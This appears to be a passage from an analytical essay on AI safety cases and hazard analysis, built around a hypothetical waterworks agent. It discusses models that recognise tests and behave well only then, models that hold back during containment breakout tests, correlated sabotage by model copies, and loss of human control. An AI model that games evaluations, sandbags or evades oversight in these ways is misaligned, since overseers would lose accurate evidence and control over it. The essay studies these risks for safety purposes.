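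Copies make a larger difference. Suppose one operator in a hundred would sabotage the works, and two operators must agree before anyone changes the chlorine limits. If the waterworks hires them independently, the chance that both are saboteurs is one in 10,000. Suppose instead that there is a one in a hundred chance that a particular model would sabotage the works. Two copies given the same information would probably make the same choice, so the chance of both agreeing to sabotage stays near one in a hundred. Requiring the second copy's approval therefore adds almost no protection, just as the tenth employer added little when all ten used the same hiring model.

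Copying also has an advantage, because a developer can put one model through the same situation a thousand times, erasing its memory in between, and then correct every copy at once. No employer can do that with a person. How useful the results are depends on whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Evidence that the model can influence

People also behave better when they know they are being assessed, but an employer can watch an operator for years afterwards, whereas a developer often has to decide about a model after a few weeks of tests.

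Suppose the waterworks agent switches off a working alarm in 1% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 3,000 tests, the developer should expect three cases, all among the 300 tests that the agent took for ordinary work. The measured rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the true one. If the developer knew how often the agent recognised a test, it could correct for this:

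True rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

That gives 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. If the developer thought the agent recognised only eight tests in ten, it would calculate 0.5%. If the agent recognised every test, there would be no cases to count and no way to correct the result, however many tests the developer ran. The share recognised is hard to measure, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

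*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 for training frontier models call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. The guidelines also recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders scored the reasoning, training could teach the model to write whatever scored well, and the reasoning would become worse evidence of what the model was doing.

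Recognising tests is only one way a model can affect the evidence about itself. Carlucci and colleagues' hazard H-7 covers all such influence. They derive from it the constraint that the company must establish and maintain its evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independently of the model.

Developers find this constraint hard to meet because their own models are such useful assistants. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI suggests using AI agents, alongside people, to clean up training data. OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their security boundaries. If they fail, the containment may be strong, or the models may have held back, as a misaligned model would have reason to do. OpenAI could check by giving the same task to human experts or another company's models and comparing how far each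 got.

The three placements differ in how much their evidence depends on the model. A developer who argues that the agent is a well-made component relies on its behaviour in tests, and a misaligned agent could behave well on purpose. An engineer who argues that a restriction holds can inspect the program that limits the chlorine dose or unplug a network cable. The model can't affect those results unless it wrote the program or can reach the cable. This is the best reason to make the worst-case assumption wherever the loss is severe and the restriction is simple enough to inspect.

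### What developers claimed in 2026

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers now make such arguments about misalignment, with varying degrees of confidence.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rests on three claims. First, Anthropic had reason to expect little misalignment, based on its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how difficult it is to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models in research. Second, its assessment found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. Third, the model could not undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

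The last claim, the argument from unreliability, is the most interesting because it doesn't require the model to have good aims. It resembles a worst-case argument about the tests themselves. But developers are working to make their models reliable on complex tasks, and when they succeed, this argument will fail and more will depend on the other claims. The argument from experience has also become harder to make, since Anthropic has disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 continued to operate in an outside organisation's systems after recognising that they were real.

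Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, assesses the model's alignment risk by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated as very low. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be no more capable than Fable 5 overall and found no new concerning alignment properties in it. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The comparison saves work, but any mistake in Fable 5's rating carries over to Opus 5. "Very low" also isn't a probability, so the waterworks couldn't use it to decide how much damage to allow for. The waterworks would need an argument about an agent that holds its own passwords and maintains its own software.

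OpenAI has been more openly doubtful. In a report on misalignment quoted by Engadget, the company wrote that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. By 18 November, OpenAI described safety cases as one of the processes it had introduced, and said it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release.

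thezvi thinks that OpenAI's list would be a great improvement but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about the method of enumerating risks. A hazard analyst should take that worry seriously. The usual defence is to keep hazards broad enough to cover causes that nobody has thought of, and a broad restriction on what a model can reach does this better than a list of bad aims it might have.

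On 1 December, InfoCom reported a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, that goes further. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. In terms of the four kinds of control, the developer could have shaped the model perfectly but still be unable to predict its behaviour or judge whether to withdraw it. An engineer at the waterworks might be unable to tell whether a new treatment method from a well-meaning agent was safe.

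Altman and Brockman therefore propose common safety standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities develop. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Each time a model was about to cross a limit, its company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce this. They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. According to a TechCrunch report cited by InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step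 reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

A better measure could turn the proposal into a hazard that a developer fully controls, whatever its model's aims:

- Hazard: The developer is running a model above an agreed capability limit without safeguards that it has shown to be adequate for that model. [loss of life, loss of human control]
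- Constraint: The developer must not run a model above an agreed capability limit until it has shown that its safeguards are adequate for that model.

There may be a limit above which no safeguards are adequate. Barrett and colleagues consider the possibility that nobody could control a very advanced AI, and suggest that trying to model its control structure could help designers see that they should not build it. Leveson and Thomas's third criterion could hide that result, because it excludes any state that designers could prevent only by not building the system. That exclusion is sensible for aircraft, because people decided long ago that they want them. But whether to build an AI that nobody could control is still an open decision, so an analyst should keep the state on the list of hazards.
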